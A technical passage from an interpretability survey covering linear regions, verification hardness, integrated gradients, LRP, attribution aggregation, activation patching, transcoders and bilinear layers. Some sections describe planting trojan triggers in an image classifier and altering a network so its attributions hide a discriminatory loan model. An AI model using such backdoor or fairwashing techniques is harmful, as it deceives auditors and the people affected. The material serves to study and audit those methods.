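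This result is of limited help to anyone who wants a complete list of regions. A handwritten digit in this dataset has 784 pixels, and a slice covers only two of those dimensions. Hanin and Rolnick's bound on the average number of regions grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of input features. When there are more features than neurons, the bound is 2ᴺ for N neurons. With 784 input pixels, a single layer of 60 neurons with random weights reaches this bound, giving more than 10¹⁸ regions.

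Exact counts exist only for very small networks. Serra and colleagues used digit classifiers with 22 hidden neurons. They represented each neuron by a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and added constraints that tie these variables to the weights. They used an optimisation program to search for every combination of on and off neurons that some input can produce. A year later, Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, called full enumeration "prohibitive" and estimated the number from samples instead.

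Most regions of an image classifier probably contain no realistic image. Finding the ones that do requires running the network on images, so a list limited to those regions would cover only the images someone had tried.

### Statements about all inputs without a list

A cleverer method might avoid the list, but some simple questions about a network's weights are hard for any method. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. With two hidden layers, it is NP-complete to decide whether the network computes anything more complicated than one linear function plus a constant. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

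The proof turns logical formulas into networks. Take the formula "not x₁, and either x₁ or x₂", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its only solution is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Stargalla and colleagues build a network that outputs 0.4 at the point (0, 1) and 0 everywhere outside a small square around it. If the formula had no solution, the same construction would give a network that outputs 0 everywhere. So anyone who could always tell from the weights whether such a network ever produces a nonzero output could also tell whether any such formula has a solution. With two features, one can try all four combinations of 0 and 1, but 100 features have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

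The same construction shows that it is hard to decide whether two networks with two or more hidden layers compute the same function. A few lines of algebra were enough to decide this for networks A and B, but no known method can decide it efficiently for all larger networks.

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be solvable in practice. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and advised the aircraft whether to turn. They wanted to prove, for example, that a network would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close and on a collision course. Checking every combination of ReLU states could take up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰.

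Their program starts without fixing any ReLU as on or off. It searches for an input that violates the property, temporarily allowing the values before and after a ReLU to be inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off, only when repairs fail. Many ReLUs don't matter for a given property, so the program can ignore them. Katz and colleagues used this method to prove several properties of networks about ten times as large as earlier tools could handle.

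Such a proof covers every input in a stated range, which no collection of attributions can do. But it answers only one yes-or-no question, which someone had to think of first, and it doesn't divide the output among the features. Size also remains a central concern. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest that compares verification tools by speed and by how well they scale. Weight-based analysis looks for readable structure in the weights rather than proving a property.

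### Why attention adds to the dependence

A ReLU network at least has a finite number of regions, each with fixed effective weights. Multiplying activations by each other removes this property. The path formula of Ancona and colleagues applies only to layers without such products. They give a small function that has one:

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

Both ReLUs are on at (3, 2) and at (5, 2), so the two inputs have the same activation pattern. The function there is (x₁ − 1) · x₂, and its gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁ − 1, which is 2 at the first input and 4 at the second. The activation pattern therefore no longer determines the effective weights.

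Attention contains products of this kind because it multiplies values by attention weights. In the earlier softmax example, scores of 2 and 1 gave attention weights of 0.731 and 0.269. Replacing the second token with one that scores 2 makes both weights 0.5. The first token's value then counts for about a third less, although neither that token nor the trained weights have changed.

In the matrix formula, a ReLU layer contributes a matrix of zeros and ones. An attention layer contributes a matrix whose entries can be any numbers between 0 and 1 and change continuously with the tokens they depend on, so no finite list of linear formulas can cover every input. Normalisation layers have a similar effect because their divisor also changes with the input.

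Even the LRP rules that hold the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed depend on the input, because those fixed values come from a forward pass on one prompt and would differ for another.

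## What does an explanation of one input leave out, and do many inputs make up for it?

Suppose someone adds one hidden neuron to an image classifier, so that its score for "dog" becomes

F(x) = f(x) + 10 · ReLU(t − 0.9)

Here f is the original score, and t is the brightness of a single trigger pixel that f ignores, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The extra term is 0 until t passes 0.9 and adds 1 to the score when the pixel is white.

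On a picture where the pixel is black, the new neuron is off, so LRP sends it no relevance. IG with a black baseline also gives the pixel 0, because the pixel matches its baseline value. On a picture where the pixel is white, the gradient along IG's path is 0 for the first nine tenths and 10 for the last tenth. Its average is 1, so the pixel gets an attribution of 1. (LRP's basic rule also gives 1 if the output neuron has no bias and the hidden neuron's bias is left out.)

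Both attributions are correct, because the extra term contributed nothing to the first score and 1 to the second. But someone who tests only pictures where the pixel is dark will get 0 every time, however many they test, even though the network always has the weight of 10.

A white baseline would expose this trigger, but only because that baseline happens to contain it. The path would start with the neuron on, so IG would give the black pixel −1. If the trigger were one white pixel beside one black pixel, as in ReLU(t₁ − t₂ − 0.9), the neuron would stay off along the whole path from either baseline to any picture without the trigger.

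### Planted triggers in a real classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) make a more general objection in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Studying a network's responses to a dataset can show only how the network handles features in that dataset, while many failures in use come from features the dataset lacks. They add that someone who already has the images that cause a failure may learn as much from how the network classifies them as from such a method.

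To test interpretability methods, researchers planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 image classifier. A trojan is a hidden association between a trigger and a wrong label. Four of the triggers were small patches, four were visual styles applied to the whole image, and four were ordinary objects. The researchers altered and relabelled one ImageNet image in 3,000 for each patch or style, relabelled about one in 1,500 for each object, and then fine-tuned the network on the modified dataset. The network then labelled images with a smiley patch "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time and images containing a fork "cicada" 30.8% of the time. Its accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

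No attribution method can highlight a patch that isn't in the image, so Casper and colleagues made the task easier. They gave 16 methods, including IG and LRP, 100 images that already contained a patch. They then correlated each heatmap with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and did the same for a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the score changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, but IG and LRP did not.

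This measure can give low scores to correct attributions, because a network may recognise a smiley by its eyes and mouth alone. A mix of positive and negative values inside the patch also lowers the correlation. The researchers used a software library's ready-made implementations, although LRP's results depend heavily on the choice of rules. The poor scores are therefore only moderate evidence against IG and LRP, but the argument about missing triggers doesn't depend on those scores.

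Casper and colleagues favour an alternative, feature synthesis, which builds an input from scratch by adjusting it until the network gives a chosen label. They tested seven existing methods and two of their own. For each method, 100 people looked at the synthesised images and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and no single method got people above 50%. None worked for the style triggers. The researchers also aimed the methods at the trojan's target label, which an auditor of an unfamiliar network would not know. They warn that real faults may be harder to find, because training on a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association.

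So feature synthesis can find some triggers that are missing from the data, but not reliably. Casper and colleagues are too dismissive of attribution when they write that its earlier successes in finding bugs were limited to searches for misleading text, because they overlook the horse tag.

### What an attribution implies about nearby inputs

An attribution for one input may not show how the model responds to similar inputs. For example, if a loan model gives income a positive attribution, that doesn't necessarily mean a higher income would help the applicant. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, under three conditions, such inferences from IG and many other methods can be no better than guessing.

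- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- The question concerns a limited range around the feature's current value, and the baseline is at least partly outside that range.
- The set of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour within the range, it must include models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

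Under these conditions, for any behaviour within the range and any number, some model has that behaviour and an attribution of exactly that number for the feature.

A function f of one feature shows what an explanation of one input can leave out. If the input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), however f behaves between 0 and 1 or just beyond 1.

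| f(x) from 0 to 0.5 | f(x) above 0.5 | IG attribution at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | 1 | Output rises |
| 3x | 2 − x | 1 | Output falls |
| 2x | 1 | 1 | No change |
| 3 − 5x | x | −2 | Output rises |

The first three functions have the same attribution but respond differently to a small increase. The first and last behave identically above 0.5 but have attributions of opposite sign. A small ReLU network can compute each of them. For example, the second is 3 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5) for x ≥ 0. In a model with more features, such a function can be added to functions of the other features, and by linearity its attribution stays the same.

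Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence in the language of hypothesis tests. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Let the specificity be the chance of correctly accepting the first hypothesis, and the sensitivity the chance of correctly rejecting it, each for the least favourable model. The theorem says

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

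A coin toss already achieves this limit, with 0.5 for each.

The theorem covers IG and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, but doesn't mention LRP. LRP's basic rule with the biases left out gives 1 for each of the first three functions in the table, because the only feature receives the whole output. If the biases receive their share of the output, the rule equals gradient × input and gives 1, −1 and 0. Those signs match the effects of a small increase in the feature, but the last two attributions no longer equal the output of 1.

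Switching to another method with similar properties is unlikely to help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* argues formally that methods satisfying the existing axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether attributions are this misleading for ordinary networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the simple models axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, and for a certain range of baselines, the sign of any complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

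They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether each method's attributions could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output on average, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. IG and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other methods that use only the network's behavior near the input did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests were hard because they treated single pixels as features, and one pixel rarely has much effect on a classifier. The results for tables are more informative, since each column has a meaning and someone might want to know what changing it would do.

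All the methods still recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, one can run the network repeatedly on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which changing ten watermark pixels by 5% changes the output by more than 1%, without false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steeply the network's output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. The theorem is compatible with completeness, but it rules out reading the attributions as predictions about other inputs without further knowledge of the model.

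The same paper recounts Srinivas and Fleuret's proof that a complete attribution in a piecewise linear model can't depend on the weights alone.

### Changing the attributions without changing the behaviour

Two networks can also agree on all the available data and still have very different attributions. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income. The model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so it discriminates heavily against women, and its attributions show this.

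The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − taxes is therefore zero, and the bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing a single decision. Anders and colleagues add 1,000 times this amount. For a man with an income of 1 (in rescaled units), the contributions become:

| Model | Gender | Income | Taxes | Score |
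|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Altered | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | 1 |

The altered model appears to depend almost entirely on money. Gradient × input, the basic LRP rule and IG with a zero baseline all give these numbers because the score is linear.

The altered model's attributions are accurate. If an applicant with an income of 1 reported taxes of 0.3 instead of 0.4, the score would jump by 100. The two models are different functions that agree wherever the tax rule holds. Anyone who knows the rule can add the contributions of income and taxes to get 0.1, which reveals the discrimination again. But the rule is a fact about the applicants, and neither the attributions nor the weights contain it.

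Anders and colleagues prove a general version for gradients, gradient × input and LRP's epsilon rule. They assume that real data occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs, as real photographs do among all possible arrangements of pixels. Training determines how the output changes along the surface but hardly constrains how it changes in directions that leave it. Far more directions leave the surface than run along it, and they dominate the gradient. Someone can therefore adjust the network to make its attributions resemble almost any chosen pattern without changing its outputs on the data.

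They also did this in practice on three collections of small images, training a copy of each network to match the original's outputs while producing heatmaps in the shape of the number 42. The copy's heatmaps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to this target (1 would be identical), and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. With a single altered network, gradients, gradient × input and IG all gave misleading heatmaps. LRP with the z⁺ rule failed in the same way.

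The effect also appeared on test images not used for training, so collecting more heatmaps from the same kind of data would only have produced more heatmaps showing a 42. The researchers' remedy is to keep only the part of the attribution that lies along the surface on which the data lie. This made manipulation considerably harder, but the surface has to be estimated from the data, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs for CIFAR-10.

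Features that determine each other cause trouble even when nobody is being dishonest. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are collinear, as income and taxes are here, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. ("Complete" describes the ranking there, and does not mean that attributions add up to an output.)

### Averaging attributions over a dataset

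The obvious way to get from single inputs to general behaviour is to compute attributions for many inputs and average them. Contributions of opposite sign can then cancel. For example, take the linear model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and two inputs:

| Input | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 6 | 1 |
| (−2, 1) | −6 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 1 |
| Average of absolute values | 6 | 1 |

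The plain average suggests that only x₂ matters, although x₁ has the larger effect on both outputs. In any linear model, the average IG attribution for feature i is

average of IGᵢ = wᵢ · (average of xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

If the baseline is the average input, each feature's attributions therefore average to zero, whatever the weights are. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this cancellation but discards the direction of each effect.

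Either kind of average depends on which inputs go into it. For network A, IG gives x₂ an average of about −0.58 over the inputs (3, 1) and (4, 1), but 0 over (0.5, 2) and (2, 3), even though the weights are the same. Averages of attributions between the units of a transcoder have the same problem. A transcoder is a wider, sparsely active layer trained to imitate one block of a network.

Another problem with averaging heatmaps is that the same part of an object appears in different places in different images. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe a network that recognises ships by the wheelhouse in some photographs and by the sails or the bow in others. The average heatmap highlights the centre of the image, which reflects how people photograph ships more than how the network recognises them.

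### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Clustering avoids some of this loss by keeping different patterns apart. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a procedure called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy.

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse photographs.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one common size.
3. Measure how similar they are to each other and group them with spectral clustering, which looks for sets of items with strong links inside the set and weak links to the rest.
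4. Use the eigenvalues from this calculation to judge how many groups are clearly separate. A large gap between two successive eigenvalues suggests well-separated groups.
5. Have a person look at the groups and work out what each has in common.

On the classifier that had learned the horse tag, SpRAy found four groups. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it lay on the tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. A person would probably count these two as one strategy. SpRAy separated them because it compares where the relevance lies, and the tag ends up in a different position when upright and wide images are converted to the same shape.

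SpRAy also found that the deep network, which had seemed to recognise horses properly, had learned to use image padding as evidence for an aeroplane. The network needs square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of their photographs, and in aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue sky. They had missed the network's use of padding when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly, which confirmed the finding.

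The best argument for aggregation is that the individual heatmaps already contained the evidence, but people noticed it only when a program grouped similar ones. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to larger collections by plotting its intermediate results as a two-dimensional map that people can inspect.

*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) introduces a similar method for tabular data, called global attribution mapping (GAM). GAM takes the absolute values of each input's attributions and rescales them to add up to 1. It then compares the resulting lists as rankings of the features and groups similar ones. For each group, it reports the number of inputs and the most central list, which shows which features mattered most.

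GAM loses the signs of the attributions, as an average of absolute values does. Network A's attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 at (3, 1) become 0.75 and 0.25, as if both features had raised the output. One of GAM's two distance measures counts only the pairs of features that two lists rank in a different order, so it treats (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) as identical, although the second feature is nearly as important as the first in one list and almost irrelevant in the other.

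Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data in which feature A determined the label for half the points and feature B for the other half. They computed attributions with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input, and GAM used these to divide 2,000 points into groups of 953 and 1,047. When A determined the label for 75% of the points, the groups had 1,436 and 564 points. The group sizes reflect how often each kind of input occurs in the data.

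With IG, the evenly divided data produced groups of 610 and 1,390 members, and the researchers report that these sizes varied greatly with the baseline. The proportions were wrong even though the researchers had searched for a baseline with a neutral output, as IG's inventors recommend. Combining 2,000 attributions did not cancel the baseline's effect, because they all used the same baseline.

A test on real data used 23 mushroom features to predict which mushrooms are poisonous. On average, seven of GAM's top ten features were also among the top ten of a separate tree-based model. Two random selections of ten from 23 would share about four, so the agreement is modestly better than chance. It also isn't clear that two different models should rely on the same features.

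### Asking what a heatmap's pixels represent

Heatmaps show where the relevant pixels are, but not what the network recognised there, and grouping heatmaps doesn't reveal this either. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by splitting LRP's result according to the hidden neurons it passes through. In convolutional networks, the split is by channel, a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image.

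Concept relevance propagation starts with an ordinary LRP backward pass. At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the rest to zero, and continues to the pixels, producing a heatmap for that channel alone. In network A at (3, 1), with the bias left out, keeping only the first hidden neuron gives attributions of 1.5 and 0, and keeping only the second gives 0 and −0.5. These sum to the full attribution because the amount each neuron passes back is proportional to the relevance it receives.

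A second step helps people find out what the channel detects. It searches a dataset for the images in which the channel was most relevant to a given class and shows the relevant parts of those images. Achtibat and colleagues rank images by relevance instead of activation because a channel can be highly active without affecting the score.

They tried this on a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap highlighted the bird's head, especially its black eye and red stripe, but didn't show whether the network used their colour or their shape. The examples for one important channel were all red, and those for another contained only dark eyes. Two other channels responded to dots on the bird's body, and this dotted texture was the most relevant feature for the prediction.

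The researchers named these concepts and acknowledge that the names are subjective. The examples come from the dataset, so a channel that responds to red in general would look like a "red bird" channel if every red thing in the dataset were a bird. The trigger neuron from the start of this section would have no useful examples in a dataset without the trigger, because its relevance would be zero for every image.

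### How much more data can help

If the dataset is a fair sample of the inputs a network will receive, aggregated attributions can help estimate how often a mechanism is active. Suppose the attributions would show the mechanism whenever it was active, but show no sign of it in 10,000 randomly chosen images. Then one can be 95% confident that it is active on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 images from the same population, since a higher rate would probably have produced at least one case. But this bound doesn't cover inputs chosen by someone who has planted a trigger and can decide when to show it to the network.

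Rare cases are also a practical problem for clustering. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy with little data and with shortcuts that were present in nearly every image of a class. They needed to know which images contained the shortcut, because most methods for retraining a network to ignore a shortcut require these labels. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small, but they knew of no broadly suitable alternative apart from labelling by hand.

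Of the correction methods tested, counterfactual knowledge distillation worked most consistently and was the only one that didn't need these labels. It changes images just enough to alter the network's decision and adds the changed images to the training data, so it can create combinations of features that the original dataset lacked.

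## Can a network's structure be read from its weights instead?

Someone who read the weights of the "dog" classifier could have noticed its trigger neuron without a picture that contained the trigger. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces methods such as IG to the question of why a model made one particular decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a model solves a whole class of problems. The paper describes understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

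Attributing the output to parts inside the network instead of to input features gives more detail about the mechanisms, but the scores still depend on the input.

### Attribution to internal parts

Researchers often use activation patching to find out which internal parts of a network matter. The method compares two prompts that differ in one detail. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda gives GPT-2 Small the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which it should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right continuation is "John". The experimenter runs the corrupted prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the original prompt, and records how much the score for "Mary" rises relative to the score for "John".

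Patching each token at each layer in turn shows where the information about the second name is. It stays at that name's token in the early layers and moves to the last token around layers 7 and 8. The experiment can't show how the model recognises that a name should come next, because that is true of both prompts.

Each patch requires its own forward pass. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient instead:

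effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the activation, m is the difference between the two scores, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every activation. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each attention head at each token for GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt.

The estimate has the same form as gradient × input and can fail in the same way. Suppose network A's clean input is (3, 1) and its corrupted input is (0, 1). On the corrupted input, the output neuron's sum is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, so its ReLU is off and the gradient is 0. Attribution patching therefore estimates the first hidden neuron's effect as 3 × 0 = 0, but actually patching that neuron's activation from 0 to 3 raises the output from 0 to 1.

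Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the entire residual stream (the running total to which each transformer block adds its output). He recommends using the method to find candidates, then checking them by real patching.

The IG version, EAP-IG (2024), averages the gradient over points between the two inputs. In network A, the output ReLU is on for the last third of the path from (0, 1) to (3, 1), so the average gradient is 1/3 and the hidden neuron's effect is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. The LRP version, RelP (2025), still uses a single backward pass but changes how that pass treats some of the transformer's operations, as AttnLRP does.

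Sharkey and colleagues report that gradient-based approximations to patching, including integrated gradients, work well in practice. They also think some form of attribution is necessary, because inputs that strongly activate a component show only a correlation. But they warn that many gradient methods give a first-order approximation, which is sometimes poor. They list efficient and accurate attribution among the open problems.

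*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares such methods on a benchmark with 12 combinations of model and task. Each method ranks the parts of a model. The test keeps the top-ranked parts unchanged, gives the others their values from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the original difference in scores remains. The paper's own method, MAttr, learns a ranking by gradient descent over many pairs of prompts. It averaged 5.6 on the official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the next entry.

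These scores can't be read as percentages, because a subset of the parts can produce a larger difference than the whole model does, which pushes the score above 1, and even a random ranking scores about 0.25. On a second measure, which gives higher scores to small sets of parts that preserve the model's preference for the right answer, IG came much closer to MAttr and sometimes did slightly better. Arora and colleagues also prove that after one step of training, MAttr's expected scores equal those of a weighted form of IG.

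Some of MAttr's rankings worked on related tasks. For example, the rankings for subtraction and addition shared two important attention heads. These rankings are more general than an explanation of one prompt, but someone still has to choose the task and write the contrasting prompts.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) removes the need for a contrasting prompt. The method stores the activations from a single forward pass and holds them fixed while it propagates the direction that raises the target token's score backward through the network. A component's attribution is the product of its activation and the direction that reaches it. A different prompt would give different activations, so the attributions still apply to only one input.

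### Relevance for individual weights

One might expect the dependence on the input to disappear if the attribution went to the weights themselves. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, extend LRP in this way. They treat the product of an activation and a weight as AttnLRP treats a product of two activations, and give each factor half the relevance:

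R(wᵢₖ) = ½ · aᵢwᵢₖ · Rₖ / zₖ

This is half of the message to neuron i under LRP's basic rule, and it still contains the activation aᵢ. The table shows the relevance of the two weights and the bias at network A's output neuron.

| Input | Weight of 1 on the first hidden neuron | Weight of −1 on the second | Bias of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| (3, −1) | 1.5 | 0 | −1 |
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

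The weights are identical in all three rows. Their relevance states how much they contributed on that input.

Liu and colleagues use these scores to reduce forgetting when a language model learns one task after another. They score the weights on data from the old task, then make smaller updates to the ones that matter most. The scores must vary with the data because the aim is to find weights that matter for one task and not another.

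Liu and colleagues' motivating experiment has a weakness. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Instruct-3B on summarising and on completing code. The two tasks shared few important weights when each had its own copy of the model, and more when one model learned both in sequence. They take the overlap as a sign of interference between the tasks. But only the second case compares scores within one model. Each weight's score includes the weight as a factor, so large weights in that model will tend to score highly for both tasks, whatever the tasks are.

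### How transcoders separate the input from the weights

Dunefsky and colleagues introduced transcoders in 2024, which imitate the feed-forward blocks of a language model with units that are easier to interpret. Each unit has an encoder vector, a list of numbers that determines what the unit responds to in the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which determines what the unit adds to the stream when active.

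Suppose unit i is in an earlier layer than unit k. Unit i adds its activation times its decoder vector to the stream, and unit k multiplies the stream by its encoder vector. The direct contribution of i to k is therefore

aᵢ · (dᵢ · eₖ)

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of i and eₖ is the encoder vector of k. Only aᵢ depends on the input. If dᵢ = (2, 1) and eₖ = (1, −0.5), the fixed part is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5. An activation of 4 then contributes 6 to unit k, and an activation of 0 contributes nothing.

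This has the same form as wᵢxᵢ in the linear model, a fixed connection times a current value. Ordinary neurons in neighbouring layers also let us separate the connection from the value, but a transcoder has few units active at a time, which makes it more likely that a person can say what each one responds to.

The separation holds fully only for the direct route between the two units. Attention layers can also carry a signal from one to the other, and normalisation rescales it on the way. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) therefore adopts a correction that Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic proposed earlier that year. The correction places a matrix between the decoder and encoder vectors to represent these other routes, with attention and normalisation held at their values for the current prompt. This makes the attributions more reliable, but the part that was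 supposed to be fixed now depends on the prompt too.

A transcoder is also trained on activations, so its vectors reflect the text that produced those activations. Sharkey and colleagues describe the same problem in sparse autoencoders, a related tool that reconstructs activations instead of imitating a block. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked good units for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on chats had them. Imitation is also imperfect. When an autoencoder with 16 million units was inserted into GPT-4, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

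### WeightLens: describing units from their connections

Golimblevskaia and colleagues use the fixed connections to describe transcoder units without a dataset. Their method, WeightLens, works through the layers from first to last.

1. Multiply the unit's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with unusually large products are candidates for what activates the unit. The decoder vector gives the tokens that the unit promotes in the output.
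2. Calculate the unit's fixed connections to all units in earlier layers, and add the tokens that describe the most strongly connected ones to the candidates.
3. Run the model on each candidate token and keep only those that activate the unit. Merge different forms of the same word.

"Unusually large" means at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average for tokens, depending on the model, and at least 3 for earlier units. This cut-off rests on the assumption that a connection is meaningful only if it is far stronger than the rest. But outliers also arise by chance. If the connections from a layer of 16,000 units followed a bell curve, about 20 would lie more than three standard deviations above the average.

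Step 3 checks the strongest connections because running the model doesn't always confirm them. WeightLens therefore needs forward passes, but on single tokens rather than a dataset. It doesn't check the tokens that a unit promotes in the output in this way, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat these tokens as optional.

They used a language model to judge the descriptions of about 250 units per layer of Gemma-2-2B. WeightLens generally scored higher than two sets of activation-based descriptions on clarity (whether the judge could write texts that activate the unit) and responsiveness (whether such texts activated it more than random ones). The activation-based descriptions scored higher on purity (whether the unit stays inactive on unrelated text). A unit that responds to "bank" in one context may respond to something else in another, and a list of single tokens doesn't capture this.

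Every method scored low on faithfulness, which is how much a unit affects the output in the direction its description implies. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the model, since changing one unit in one block rarely has much effect.

The main limitation is coverage. WeightLens found a validated description for 58.8% of the units in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Coverage dropped in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. Layer 12 of Gemma had few units that a single token could activate, although only about six units in that layer are active at once. Activation-based descriptions were also poor for the units WeightLens could not describe, so the difficulty isn't specific to reading weights.

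One unit in layer 12 responds to references to something the text has already mentioned, including phrases with "this", "former" or "latter". No single token activates such a unit, because it responds to the relation between two places in the text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues identified its role with a second method, CircuitLens, which traces the unit's activation through the attention heads to earlier tokens. CircuitLens needs real text, and they ran it on 24 million tokens and, in another version, on 2.3 billion. The larger collection gave the best descriptions.

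### Interference between connections

Some strong connections do nothing useful. Researchers call this interference, and it occurs because a transcoder has many more units than the residual stream has dimensions, so the units' vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. In two dimensions, for example, at most two can be. If three units have vectors of length 1 spread out evenly in two dimensions, the vectors are 120° apart and the dot product of any two is −0.5. Each unit therefore has a connection of −0.5 to each of the other two, even if the units are unrelated.

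A network can tolerate interference between units that are rarely active together. Suppose one unit responds to French, a later one responds to Python code, and the connection between them has a weight of −2. On ordinary text, the French unit will almost never be active when the Python unit should be, so the connection hardly matters. Judged by weight alone, a connection of 0.5 looks only a quarter as strong, but it could matter much more if the earlier unit has an activation of 6 whenever the later one is active, because it then contributes 3 each time.

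Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that Ameisen and colleagues found interference to be a major challenge in reading transcoder weights and addressed it with target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). TWERA averages the attributions between two units over a dataset, and counts cases more when the later, or target, unit is more active. In such an average, the French connection would nearly vanish and the weaker connection would become strong.

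The corrected connections often differed greatly from the original ones, which suggests that the raw weights were a poor guide to which connections the model uses. However, the corrected connections are sensitive to the choice of dataset, as any average of attributions is.

### Bilinear layers

A ReLU layer is hard to read from its weights because the input decides which of them take effect. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this by changing the layer. Many current transformers already multiply two weighted sums together after passing one of them through an activation function. A bilinear layer leaves the activation function out, so a hidden neuron computes

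g(x) = (Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ) · (Σⱼ vⱼxⱼ) = Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ, with Qᵢⱼ = ½(wᵢvⱼ + wⱼvᵢ)

The interaction matrix Q has one entry for each pair of inputs. It is the same for every x because no neurons switch on or off. The interaction matrix for an output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' interaction matrices.

A matrix for hundreds of inputs is still difficult to read, so Pearce and colleagues split it into eigenvectors. An eigenvector u is a pattern over the inputs, and its eigenvalue λ gives its strength and sign. The output becomes

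Σₘ λₘ (uₘ · x)²

For the product x₁x₂, the interaction matrix has 0 on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues of ½ and −½, so

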